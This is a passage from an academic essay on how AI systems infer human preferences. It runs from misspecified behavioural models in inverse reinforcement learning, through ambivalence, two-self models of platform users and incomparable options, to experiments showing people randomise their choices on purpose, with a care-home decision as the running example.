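| Network that learns the bias, starting near optimal | 86% | 89% | 64% |
| Network that learns the bias with neither assumption | 3% | 3% | 72% |
| Exact planner in place of a network | 72% | 98% | 26% |

The learner with neither assumption predicted moves best, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. The theorem would lead us to expect this, because the network found a pair that reproduced the behaviour well, but nothing made it favour the correct one. The exact planner, by contrast, recovered an optimal demonstrator's rewards almost perfectly but predicted only about a quarter of the moves, partly because several moves are often equally good.

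Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the bias helped, but that the benefit was much smaller than the loss from using a neural network instead of an exact planner. They based this on a demonstrator who makes no errors, where the exact planner earned 98 per cent and the neural networks about 87. When the demonstrator planned optimally but made random errors, the exact planner earned 9 per cent and the networks that learned the bias earned 91. The exact planner is therefore the better choice only if the people it learns from make few random errors.

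Applying the method to real people would be difficult because few will complete thousands of tasks in which a developer already knows exactly what they want. Shah and colleagues also recognise that people probably have different biases in different tasks, so the biases a learner finds in someone's route-finding may not apply to her decisions about her father.

### How wrong a behavioural model can be

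Since no behavioural model will be exactly right, it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to slightly wrong preferences or badly wrong ones. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors the standard models tolerate when data are unlimited. Their weaker standard of success requires the inferred reward function to have the same best actions as the true one, and their stronger standard requires it to rank every possible way of behaving in the same order.

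A learner that assumes optimal choice tolerates no misspecification by either standard. The logit model does much better. It finds the best actions as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often, even if her errors don't follow the logit formula. So if the woman really prefers the care home and says yes more often than no, the logit model will infer her preference correctly, whatever makes her say no. It fails for someone like the smoker who wishes to quit.

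By the stronger standard, the logit model tolerates only a wrong rationality level. This is consistent with the finding that overestimating someone's rationality is harmful, because Skalse and Abate's learner has unlimited data and can shrink all its utilities to compensate, whereas a learner with only a few choices and a fixed set of candidate utilities can't. A related model, causal entropy maximisation, assumes that people weigh reward against keeping their actions varied. By the same standard, it tolerates only a wrong estimate of that weighting.

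None of these models is robust to a wrong discount rate, or to a wrong belief about how actions change the world. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a nearly correct discount rate doesn't guarantee nearly correct inferred rewards. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when two functions rank all behaviour identically, to 1, when they are opposites. However small the error in the discount rate, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is close to having no relation to the true rewards.

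A made-up example shows how such a small error can matter so much. Suppose a learner assumes that someone values tomorrow's rewards at 90 per cent of today's. It could add to its reward function a reward of 90 for entering a certain place and a penalty of 100 for leaving it the next day. At the assumed rate, the penalty is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 today, so the two cancel and the learner's predictions stay the same, even if both are multiplied by a million. But if her true rate is 91 per cent, each visit is worth 90 − 91 = −1, or −1 million after the multiplication. A system that used this reward function to plan for her at the true rate would accept almost any other loss to avoid the place, although she has nothing against it.

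A sensible learner would have no reason to add such enormous rewards, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions might remove some of the problem. For instance, if only one step in a task carries any reward, the discount rate doesn't affect which course of action is best. The earlier choice between 6 and 10 was also restricted, because the learner had only two amounts to rank. However, that example used hyperbolic discounting, which the 2024 paper leaves as an open question.

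The same paper shows that slight changes in behaviour can also lead to large errors in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function, including the logit model. Someone who says yes 50.1 per cent of the time behaves almost identically to someone who says yes 49.9 per cent of the time, but the fitted gap is 0.004 in favour of yes for the first and 0.004 in favour of no for the second. Skalse and Abate's distance does not depend on the size of a preference, so it puts these two as far apart as opposites.

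The mistake is harmless if she hardly cares either way, but a small gap does not show that she is indifferent. She may be torn, in which case a wrong recommendation could matter a great deal to her.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though they also find a bad worst case. When actions vary continuously, as steering does, for any assumed model and any set of recorded actions there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose reward function the learner gets badly wrong. Their proof constructs this person by changing her behaviour at precisely the recorded actions. In their example, under certain reward functions, she is a billion times more drawn to a tiny range around the recorded action than the model predicts. Hong and colleagues reasonably think such people are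 unlikely to exist.

Their main theorem states that the expected squared error in the inferred rewards is at most 2/c times the mismatch between the model and the person's behaviour. Mismatch here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. The constant c is larger when choices respond more sharply to rewards. If the theorem's conditions hold, the limit on the error falls steadily as the model improves.

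The main condition, log-concavity, is roughly that once raising an option's reward has made an action less attractive, raising the reward further can't make that action more attractive. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails, even though it seems natural.

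Even when the condition holds, the limit can be very loose. Hong and colleagues give a formula for the limit on the mismatch that a wrong discount rate can cause. With four possible actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.90 and 0.91, the limit is about 8.9. A model that assigned equal probability to the four actions would never have a mismatch above 1.4. The limit is therefore almost uninformative unless the error in the discount rate is far smaller than 0.01.

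Hong and colleagues' experiments are better evidence for their optimism. The researchers simulated people who were short-sighted, who overestimated their control over events, or who were still learning a task. The error in the inferred rewards stayed small when the learner's model of the person was only slightly wrong. They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the landing pad's location from this play. Its estimates improved, with no sudden failures, as the researchers moved its model in steps from near-perfect play towards the way people actually played.

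These tests were fairly easy because the learner had only one unknown number to find each time, such as the position of the pad, and because the researchers had already recorded the players' real behaviour and could move the model straight towards it. A developer without that record might correct one bias and leave another in place, which could make the inferred preferences worse before they got better.

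Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, which is by the distance between reward functions. If all the rewards in a function are tiny, flipping the sign of each one moves the function only a short distance, even though it now rewards the opposite behaviour. Doubling every reward can move it a long way without changing which behaviour is best. They add that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, when usually many fit equally well. These objections matter little when the learner only has to locate a landing pad, because distance from the pad's true position is a sensible measure of error, but they matter much more when it has to work out everything a person values.

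The care-home case is harder than either pair of researchers assumes, because the possible misspecification is not small. If good visits lull the woman, four of her ten answers are errors, and if bad visits wear her down, the other six are. Both explanations also depend on one set of answers being wrong.

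## Conflicting desires within one person

The woman in the care-home case may be torn between her father's safety and her promise to him, without being mistaken in either set of answers. The last two explanations of the case each treat one set as mistaken. If she is torn, a learner that searched her answers for a bias would be looking for one that does not exist.

People often call themselves ambivalent when they do not care either way. Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, use the word for the opposite condition, in which a person has too much desire. Swindell (2010), in *Ambivalence*, describes someone who has to spend the day at the beach or the park and feels no pull towards either. If he went to the beach on six days out of ten, his record would match the woman's. Offering each of them a third option would reveal the difference. He would probably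 not care about his, whereas a carer who came in at night could give the woman much of both things she wants.

Ambivalence also differs from uncertainty, which information can remove. Feldman and Hazlett's main example is a person deciding whether to have a child. She wants to raise a child and pass on her family's traditions, but she also wants to sleep through the night, and she worries that the child might be unhappy. She can see that having a child would be both good and bad. Learning more might sharpen each desire without ending the conflict.

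Someone who changes her mind stops wanting what she wanted before, while an ambivalent person still wants the option she rejects. A record of choices may not show the difference. Feldman and Hazlett imagine someone who spends part of the drive to work planning to eat an éclair and the rest planning not to. She may want both to eat it and not to eat it throughout the drive, even though she seems to change her mind several times before she parks.

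Temptation is different from ambivalence. For Feldman and Hazlett, a person is ambivalent about something only if she wants it, wants the opposite, and judges neither to be better. A recovering addict may want drugs badly but still judge that it would be best not to take them. Acting does not end ambivalence. The woman could sign the care home's forms because the deadline had arrived and be as torn afterwards as before.

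Swindell uses a wider definition, under which a person can decide and remain ambivalent. An extreme case is a 70-year-old man who was paralysed from the neck down in a car accident and depended on a ventilator. His family, his doctors and an ethicist talked with him for weeks about whether to withdraw the ventilator, and he still did not know what he wanted. A milder case is John, who feels called to become a Catholic priest but decides to marry his fiancée, with whom he has a daughter. He keeps his mind off websites about the priesthood, but the desire comes back whenever he drives past a church.

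Suppose John occasionally gives in and opens one of those websites. A recommender that learns from clicks would show him more of them. One that treated the clicks as a lapse, like an addict's, would also get his preferences wrong, because he values the priesthood even though he has given it up.

### Frankfurt's case for taking a side

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that a person should resolve ambivalence wherever possible. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) starts from the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether to identify with it, meaning to accept it as their own. Until they accept it, he argues, the desire gives them a problem but not yet a reason to act.

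In Frankfurt's example, a loving father has a sudden urge to kill his son. Frankfurt thinks the urge gives him no reason at all to do it, whereas many philosophers would say it gives him a weak reason that much stronger reasons outweigh. For Frankfurt, the father rejects the urge so completely that it has no place in his order of preferences, not even at the bottom. A logit learner cannot reproduce Frankfurt's judgement from behaviour alone, because it treats an act as evidence of what a person values even if the person rejects the desire behind it.

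On Frankfurt's account, a person's will is free when she is moved by the desire she wants to be moved by. She is wholehearted when nothing in her opposes that desire. An ambivalent person falls short of this because she identifies with desires on both sides, and in an essay that Swindell quotes, Frankfurt treats ambivalence as "a disease of the will". To be cured, the woman only has to become clear about which side she is on; neither desire has to weaken. Her promise might pull at her as hard as before, but she would now see that pull as something to resist.

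Brunero's *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance* sets out Frankfurt's main argument for calling ambivalence a disease. The argument compares ambivalence with holding contradictory beliefs. Frankfurt thinks irrationality is a way of defeating oneself, and that an ambivalent person defeats herself by trying to have things both ways, so she gets nowhere.

Brunero points out that that last step is an exaggeration. In his example, Sally could become a philosopher and find the work fulfilling, or work in Silicon Valley and give far more to charity. She can choose philosophy and succeed at it while still feeling drawn to the other career. Brunero grants for the sake of argument that she might do better if she were wholehearted, though he regards this as a question for psychologists. Even if it is true, it doesn't make her irrational. Lack of sleep would also make her a less effective philosopher,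 but it wouldn't make her irrational in the way that believing a contradiction would.

Frankfurt conceded that ambivalence is sometimes reasonable, but held that it is at best a necessary evil. According to *In Praise of Ambivalence*, others in this tradition add that it prevents people from governing themselves and from fully affirming their choices. The woman might recognise the second objection, because whatever she decides about her father, she is unlikely to feel that she has simply done the right thing.

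### Ambivalence as a fitting response

Feldman and Hazlett argue that wanting incompatible things can be the correct response to the facts. A choice can be good in one respect and bad in another, and it is fitting to want whatever is good. So if it would be good to have a child and also good not to, it is fitting to want both, and someone who wanted only one would be overlooking something.

The comparison with contradictory beliefs is weak because someone who holds two contradictory beliefs must be wrong about one of them, while two conflicting desires can each respond to something of real value. The woman's father would be safer in the home, and her promise also matters.

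But the argument so far defends only having the conflict, not leaving it unresolved. In Feldman and Hazlett's example of a poisoned éclair, it is fitting to want the éclair because it is delicious and to refuse it because it is poisoned, but nobody should have trouble deciding. They think it is reasonable to leave a conflict unresolved when the options seem equally good or impossible to compare, when the situation is too complicated to judge, or when the choice would itself change what the person values. Deciding about a parent's care is at least complicated enough to qualify.

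They also doubt that wholeheartedness is worth its drawbacks. Suppose the woman decides that her promise was mere sentiment. If she still wants to keep it, she is now struggling with a part of herself that she disowns, which may well feel worse than a conflict between two things she values. If she no longer wants to keep it, she has abandoned something that mattered to her. Marino (2011), in *Ambivalence, valuational inconsistency, and the divided self*, similarly holds that "an internally divided self can be a fully rational and good self".

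In *The Benefits of Ambivalence and the Context of Suicide Intervention*, Ventham and Coninx quote Marino with approval and add that ambivalence can help people understand their options, because people notice, remember and imagine more about what they want. Their example is Aoife, an academic who has to choose between a job in Italy and staying near her partner and family. Because she wants both, she listens when people talk about Italy and also dwells on what she would miss at home, so she understands each life better than someone drawn to only one. The same process can also mislead her, for instance by drawing her towards a job that no longer exists.

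Their other, far more serious case is suicide. Research suggests that strengthening a person's ambivalence, when she wants both to die and to live, can sometimes help prevent it. A system designed to move everybody towards a single clear desire would be dangerous here. Ventham and Coninx also argue that ambivalence alone does not show that a person's capacity to decide is defective, and so does not by itself justify overriding her.

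Frankfurt and his critics disagree more in theory than about many actual cases. His account works well for the unwilling addict, which his critics do not dispute, but it is much less convincing for the woman, who has considered both desires and stands by both.

### Whether a utility function can contain a conflict

Some philosophers deny that such desires conflict. Feldman and Hazlett discuss Frank Jackson's example of someone who would like wine with dinner but decides against it because he has exercises to mark afterwards. On Jackson's view, this person prefers marking to drinking. His wish for wine amounts to ranking an evening with wine above the same evening without it, which is consistent with ranking an evening of marking above both.

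A reward function can represent desires in this way. Suppose the woman's reward function assigns 6 to her father's safety and 5 to keeping her promise. The care home scores 6 and leaving him at home scores 5. A night carer who provided 80 per cent of the safety while he stayed at home would score 4.8 + 5 = 9.8. A system with this function would still count her weaker desire and would have good reason to look for the compromise. This is a serious objection to the claim that optimisation always discards inner conflict.

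However, it depends on two conditions. The function must have separate parts, which a learner that fits one score to yes and another to no cannot find. The woman must also have settled how much each part counts. Feldman and Hazlett reply to Jackson that one can easily imagine a diner who prefers neither the wine nor the marking to the other, and so breaks the rule that preferences must be complete. If the woman is like that diner, the designer has supplied the numbers 6 and 5.

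### A model with two selves

Some designers model inner conflict by giving the person two sets of preferences. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) applies this idea to people scrolling through posts or videos. It begins with a guest at a party who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Like the host, the platform in the paper's model aims to make its users happy but sees only what they do, in this case how long they stay. Any harm it does therefore comes from its model of their behaviour, not from a wish to sell advertising.

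Each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to continue with probability q. Each item also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. The impulsive self responds only to the current item. With probability p, the impulsive self takes over and the user moves straight on to the next item. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave.

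A visit therefore has two phases. In the first, the user watches the items she wants, 1/(1 − q) of them on average, and each is worth v − W to her after allowing for her time. In the second, she has had enough but cannot leave until an item fails to grip her. This takes p/(1 − p) more items on average, and each costs her W and gives her nothing. Adding the two phases gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

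expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self can foresee all this, so if the expected utility is negative, the user does not open the app and both quantities are zero.

Suppose each item is worth 2 to her while she is still interested, the time she spends on it would be worth 1 elsewhere, and the probability that she stays interested is 0.9.

| Pull of the impulsive self (p) | Average session length | Expected utility |
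|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 (10/11) | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that kept making its content more gripping would see sessions lengthen steadily until its users suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues liken this to going "cold turkey". They prove that when only p changes, the content that produces the longest sessions always leaves users with zero utility, meaning the visit is worth no more to them than whatever else they would have done with the time.

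Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If p is zero, meaning the user has no impulsive self, and q rises to about 0.947, the average session is again 19 items, but the user's utility is 19 instead of 1. A platform could tell these two cases apart by how session lengths vary. The most common session length is one item when p is zero, but nine or ten when p and q are both 0.9.

But in other cases even that would not help, because swapping p and q does not change the distribution of session lengths. Suppose each item is worth 6. One user stays interested with probability 0.9 and is gripped with probability 0.5, and another has these probabilities reversed. Both watch 11 items on average, and a platform could not tell them apart by session length, however many visits it recorded. Yet the first user gets a utility of 49 because she spends most of her visit watching what she wants, while the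 second gets a utility of 1 because she spends most of hers trying to leave.

Gripping items are often enjoyable too, so platforms should not necessarily remove them all. If each item is worth 2 + p in the original example, raising p from zero to about 0.68 increases the user's utility from 10 to 14.7, while the average session grows from 10 items to about 12. Raising p further lengthens sessions to about 29 items, while utility falls to zero. Session length is therefore a good guide to utility only until p reaches about 0.68.

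Session length can also mislead when no impulsive self is involved. A series of instructional videos may hold people's attention because it takes so long to get to the point. If p is zero, q is 0.95 and each item is worth 1.2, the average session is 20 items and the utility is 4. If the videos are shorter and better, with q at its original value of 0.9 and each item worth the original 2, the average session falls to 10 items but the utility rises to 10.

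Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how much they wanted to watch. In the third row of the table, a user who watched 19 items would say they wanted to watch 10, and the platform could infer p from the difference. The platform could also ask users how satisfied they were. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop watching. Minimising regret would be a poor goal, though, because a person who never visits has nothing to regret.

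### Evidence from real users

Experiments provide some evidence that time spent and benefit diverge outside the model. Kleinberg and colleagues cite studies in which researchers induced people to stay off social media. The participants did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. A learner that measured value by hours of use would have predicted a large loss.

These results show a gap between use and happiness, which is not quite the same as a gap between use and preference. Someone may follow the news because she thinks she ought to know what is happening, even though it makes her miserable, and she might not want a platform to hide it. The results also do not show which content causes the gap, so a platform cannot use them to decide what to change.

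People's efforts to restrict their own choices are more direct evidence of conflict. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, gives the example of someone who pays a personal trainer to force her out of bed at 6 a.m. She would not need to pay if she could rely on herself to carry out her plans, and by paying she shows which of her desires she wants to win. People who have not taken a side have no reason to buy such help, so this kind of evidence can reveal temptation but rarely ambivalence.

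### Which self counts

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. Peysakhovich does the same in a version of inverse reinforcement learning. In his example, a person on a diet chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. Her impulsive self values the doughnut at 1 and the smoothie at 0, while her reflective self values them at −1 and 1. Resisting the doughnut takes effort, which lowers the reflective self's utility by some multiple of what the impulsive self gives up.

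If that multiple is 3, the smoothie is worth 1 − 3 = −2 after subtracting the effort of resisting the doughnut, so she takes the doughnut, which is worth −1. An ordinary learner infers that she prefers doughnuts and keeps the house stocked with them. Peysakhovich's learner estimates both sets of values and acts on those of the reflective self. It might keep doughnuts out of the house so that she could have the smoothie with nothing to resist, which is worth 1.

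Peysakhovich considers it an advantage of such models that they can be used to determine clearly whether an intervention helps, whereas with hyperbolic discounting one has to ask which day's preferences matter. But he acknowledges that this requires assuming the reflective self's utility is the person's true utility.

The reflective self looks further ahead, and dieters usually say they want it to win. But Frankfurt's test is whether the person identifies with a desire, which has little to do with how quickly the desire arises. One of his examples of a free will is a person who wants to act from warm and generous feelings and does so. Such feelings can arise quickly. A person can also disown a conclusion reached by careful thought. If the woman's immediate answer is no, because she promised, and she gets to yes only by weighing the consequences of a fall, she may feel that no is the more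 honest answer.

A designer could try to avoid choosing between the two selves by adding their utilities together. In the diet example, the doughnut would total 0 and the smoothie 1. But suppose the impulsive self values the doughnut at 3, and resisting takes only 1 unit of effort for each unit of value given up. The total effort is still 3, so she behaves exactly as before, but the doughnut now totals 2 and the smoothie still totals 1. The designer cannot tell from her choices between the two which scale is right. The same problem arises when comparing the strength of different people's preferences.

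Both models describe temptation, in which the reflective self has one consistent set of values and all the conflict comes from outside it. In the care-home case, the conflict is within the woman's reflective self, because she endorses both desires when she thinks carefully. A learner that fitted two selves to her answers would have to give each self a different desire. If she happened to say no a little faster than yes, the learner could classify her promise as an impulse and help her overcome it.

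### Purified preferences and the inner rational agent

Behavioural welfare economists face the same problem when they judge whether a policy is good for people who choose inconsistently. They often use preference purification, which means working out what a person would have chosen without bias, temptation or error, and treating that as her true preference. A learning system that prioritises the reflective self's preferences does this automatically.

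The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that preference purification presupposes an inner rational agent. The method works only if a coherent set of preferences remains once the distortions are removed. Psychology may explain why the woman says yes after a bad visit and no after a good one, but that doesn't show she has a definite ranking unaffected by exhaustion or relief. Without those feelings, she might still care about both safety and her promise, with nothing to determine their relative weight.

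The objection to an inner agent does not depend on taking the agent literally, so calling it a convenient way of talking does not answer the objection. Peysakhovich reasonably says that describing the two systems' desires does not mean that little people are fighting inside anyone's head. But his reflective self still has a reward function that ranks every pair of outcomes, and the person may not have such a ranking.

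A better reply is to purify preferences less. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, also behavioural welfare economists, offer a way to do this. Roughly, one option counts as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available, leaving aside clear errors. Her ranking can therefore have gaps. The woman has chosen both yes and no, so unless some of her answers were errors, neither ranks above the other.

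However, the rule often gives no answer where people want one. A dieter who orders a smoothie for tomorrow but takes a doughnut today has chosen each over the other. To conclude that the smoothie is better for her, an economist has to dismiss today's choice as an error, and so side with her reflective self after all. For a smoker who wishes to quit but has never refused a cigarette, the rule ranks smoking above quitting unless someone excludes nearly all of the smoker's choices.

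A person's own judgement can often justify discounting some of their behaviour. If a smoker says that they want to quit and pays for help with it, a system can discount their smoking without assuming that they have a complete and consistent ranking of everything else. Likewise, many of the lottery players who saw their own reversals chose to correct them. In each case, the person has endorsed a particular correction, and we can make sense of that without assuming an inner rational agent.

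This supports a limited version of what the two-self learners do. If a user says she wanted to watch 10 videos but she watched 19, the platform has good reason to make it easier to stop after 10. That does not justify treating her slower choices as the true ones in every decision. The platform also needs to check that her stated wish is stable, because her answer may depend on when she is asked.

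The woman has not given such a verdict. On Frankfurt's account, accepting a desire would make it her own, when before it was only something she felt. If he is right, her decision to stand by one desire would partly create her preference, so no analysis of her ten earlier answers could reveal it in advance.

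## Options a person cannot rank

Until the woman in the care-home case takes a side, the two answers may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better for her and they are not equally good. Many philosophers call this incommensurability, and some reserve "incomparable" for a narrower case. Incomparability differs from ambivalence, which is about what she wants rather than how the options rank.

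### The small-improvement argument

Someone who is indifferent between two options and someone who cannot rank them may both give inconsistent answers. The usual test is to improve one option slightly and see whether the person then prefers it. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between two successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be.

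The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the general form of this argument. Applied to the woman, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The care home is neither better nor worse than keeping her father at home.
2. The same care home with fees £5 a week lower is better than the care home.
3. The cheaper care home is still not better than keeping him at home.
4. So the care home and keeping him at home are not equally good.

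The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equal options must also be better than the other. If two routes to work both take thirty minutes and only time matters, saving a minute on one makes it the better route. But an extra £5 a week would hardly settle whether to break a promise to one's father.

R. Duncan Luce, whose assumption about odds leads to the logit model, published a version of this argument for preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. The logit model cannot represent the case, because if two options have the same score, any improvement to one puts it ahead.

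### Ignorance, vagueness or parity

Some critics deny the first premise. They think one option is better and the woman just doesn't know which. This is plausible for part of her problem, since she doesn't know how often her father would fall at home. It is less plausible for the rest, because no fact she could look up seems to settle how to weigh a promise against the risk of a fall.

Others think the trouble is vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not help. In the same way, it may be neither true nor false that the care home is better. John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness rules out incommensurability. His argument depends on a principle about comparisons to which other philosophers have offered many counterexamples. A simpler argument for the vagueness view is that everyone already accepts vagueness, so nothing more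 mysterious is needed.

In *The possibility of parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) argues that two options can be "on a par", a fourth way of comparing besides better, worse and equal. One of her examples is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal.

Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo can still be compared. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up, and so on up to Michelangelo.

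That principle is the weak point. With the thousand cups of coffee, differences too small to taste added up to an obvious one. Comparability might likewise end somewhere along the series, even if no single step seems large enough to cause this.

A person can still prefer one of two options that are on a par in value. Wlodek Rabinowicz defines two options as on a par when it is reasonable to prefer either. On this definition, the woman could come to firmly prefer the care home, and another woman in the same position could firmly prefer the other option, without either being mistaken.

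### Hard choices and machines

Chang thinks AI developers have overlooked parity. In the New Statesman (2021), she objected that AI treats values as quantities like length or weight, so that either one option must be better or the options must be equal and a coin toss will do.

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes designing machines to recognise hard choices, meaning choices between options on a par, and to involve people in making them. Chang grants that some advanced systems already allow for uncertainty, incomparability and vagueness. In those cases, Chang argues, nothing about the options themselves rules out choosing at random, but it is never permissible to settle a hard choice by tossing a coin. If Chang is right, a chatbot that reproduced the woman's six-to-four split by answering at random would be treating her badly.

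Chang's contrast seems too sharp. An uncertain person often has good reason to find out more before choosing, so uncertainty doesn't always permit a coin toss. It is also unclear what is wrong with tossing a coin if either option would be justified. Chang answers that a person can commit to one option and so give herself a new reason to stick to it. A coin toss alone doesn't create that reason, although she could toss a coin and then commit to the result.

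Even a system that keeps several objectives separate may have difficulty recognising hard choices. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents built on multi-objective optimisation cannot identify incommensurability. One difficulty is that objectives conflict far more often than options are incomparable. One care home might be very slightly less safe than another but next door to the woman's house, so she could see her father every day. Her objectives would conflict, but she would have no trouble choosing.

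### Why forced answers look like errors

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show what happens when a learner makes someone choose between options she cannot rank. They suppose she has two competing utilities instead of one. The numbers below are made up to fit the care-home case.

| Option | Utility that leans towards safety | Utility that leans towards the promise |
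|---|---|---|
| Care home | 6 | 4 |
| Cheaper care home | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| Staying at home | 4 | 6 |
| Staying at home with a night carer | 8.8 | 9.2 |

She prefers one option to another only when it scores higher on both utilities. She therefore prefers the cheaper care home to the ordinary one, and the night carer to everything else. Although she is not irrational in any way, she cannot rank either care home against staying at home without a carer, as in the small-improvement argument.

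Now suppose she has to answer yes or no. Benavoli and colleagues assume she combines the utilities, giving weight w to one and 1 − w to the other. She has no settled weight, so she uses a slightly different one each time. The care home then scores 4 + 2w and staying at home scores 6 − 2w, and she says yes whenever w is above 0.5. If w averages 0.525 with a standard deviation of 0.1, she says yes about 60 per cent of the time.

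In general, the chance that she picks X over Y is approximately

P(X over Y) = Φ(average lead of X / (τ × |d₁ − d₂|))

Here d₁ and d₂ are X's leads on the two utilities, and the average lead combines them using her average weight. τ is the standard deviation of that weight, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. For the woman, the average lead is 0.525 × 2 − 0.475 × 2 = 0.1 and the denominator is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, which gives Φ(0.25), or 60 per cent.

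This is almost the same formula statisticians use for someone with a single utility who makes random errors. A learner trained only on her forced answers will therefore model her as an error-prone person who slightly prefers the care home. The approximation holds when the weight doesn't vary much. Benavoli and colleagues note that other ways of resolving the conflict can have the same effect.

Forcing an answer also spoils the small-improvement test. When the fees fall, her chance of saying yes rises from 60 to 69 per cent, much as it would if she had a single utility and made errors. If she could say "I can't rank these", she would say it both before and after the fees fell.

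Her forced answers still show a trace of the conflict. On average, the cheaper care home scores 0.1 higher than the ordinary one, and the ordinary one scores 0.1 higher than staying at home. Yet she always picks the cheaper home over the ordinary one, because it scores higher under every weighting. A learner that assumes one utility and a fixed amount of noise would predict the same split for both questions. However, similar options could also produce this pattern if passing influences, such as tiredness, affected both equally.

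Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people report that they cannot choose, and learning several utilities from the reports. If a person picks one of two options, the learner looks for utilities that agree it is better, and if the person keeps both, it looks for utilities that disagree about which is better. In a simulation of a person with two utilities, the method recovered both from 100 choices among 60 options, apart from differences in scale that would not affect any choice.

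Each utility can combine safety and the promise. In the table, the first could give 60 per cent of its weight to safety and 40 per cent to the promise, and the second could do the reverse. Both would then favour a home that was slightly less safe but kept much more of the promise. This partly solves the problem of telling hard trade-offs from easy ones, because the learner can infer from her reports how far apart the two weightings are. But the demonstration fixed the number of utilities at two in advance, and real people may be much less reliable at reporting incomparability.

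### Evidence that people switch on purpose

The simplest revealed-preference rule treats the woman's divided answers as indifference. *Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) replaces the Weak Axiom with a weaker condition that may let an observer tell indifference from indecision. Roughly, if she is indifferent between two options, they should be interchangeable in her other choices. The ordinary care home and staying at home are not interchangeable if she prefers the cheaper care home to the ordinary one but not to staying at home.

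This is a theoretical result, and later experiments looked for such people. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let participants select more than one option from each menu, to work out which options each person preferred, was indifferent between or could not decide between. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) describes participants who departed from textbook rationality by putting off some decisions rather than choosing inconsistently. For most of them, incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than ordinary rational choice did. Forcing those people to answer every question might have made them look inconsistent.

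The best-known evidence that people deliberately change their answers to the same question comes from Agranov and Ortoleva's *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015). They gave 80 undergraduates repeated choices between lotteries and paid them for one round picked at random. In one part, repeats of the same question were far apart and came without warning. In another, participants knew that each question would come three times in a row.

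When the repeats were far apart, 90 per cent of participants gave different answers to the same question at least once, and 71 per cent still did when the repeats came in a row. Forgetting or a change of mood cannot easily explain the second result, because those answers were only moments apart.

Nearly all the switching occurred on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. In one of these, a lottery paid 38 tokens three times in four and 77 otherwise, while the other was equally likely to pay 16 or 94. The average payouts differed by 7.25 tokens, and 39 per cent of participants switched when the repeats were far apart. In another question, one option always paid 17 tokens and the other paid 17 or 18. The average payouts differed by only half a token, but just 6 per cent switched. A person with two utilities would produce this pattern, though 17 and 18 are also much easier to compare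 than two complicated lotteries.

Participants could sometimes pay a token, worth five cents, to have a computer toss a coin for them, and 29 per cent did so at least once. Of those who switched choices between consecutive repeats, 79 per cent said afterwards that they did so deliberately, often to spread their risk. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that deliberate randomisation was the main cause of the switching.

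The scores in the table show why someone might want to randomise. If she judges each option by whichever utility rates it lower, the care home and staying at home are both worth 4. A coin toss between them averages 5 on both utilities, so she prefers the toss. A person who maximised the average of a single utility would never strictly prefer the toss to both options, because its average cannot exceed the value of the better option.

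Smaller follow-up experiments suggest that the behaviour also occurs with larger stakes and in choices other than gambles. About half of participants switched on a single lottery question when the stakes were ten times higher. In other experiments, 34 per cent switched when choosing between sums of money at different dates, and 42 per cent switched when choosing how to divide money between people.

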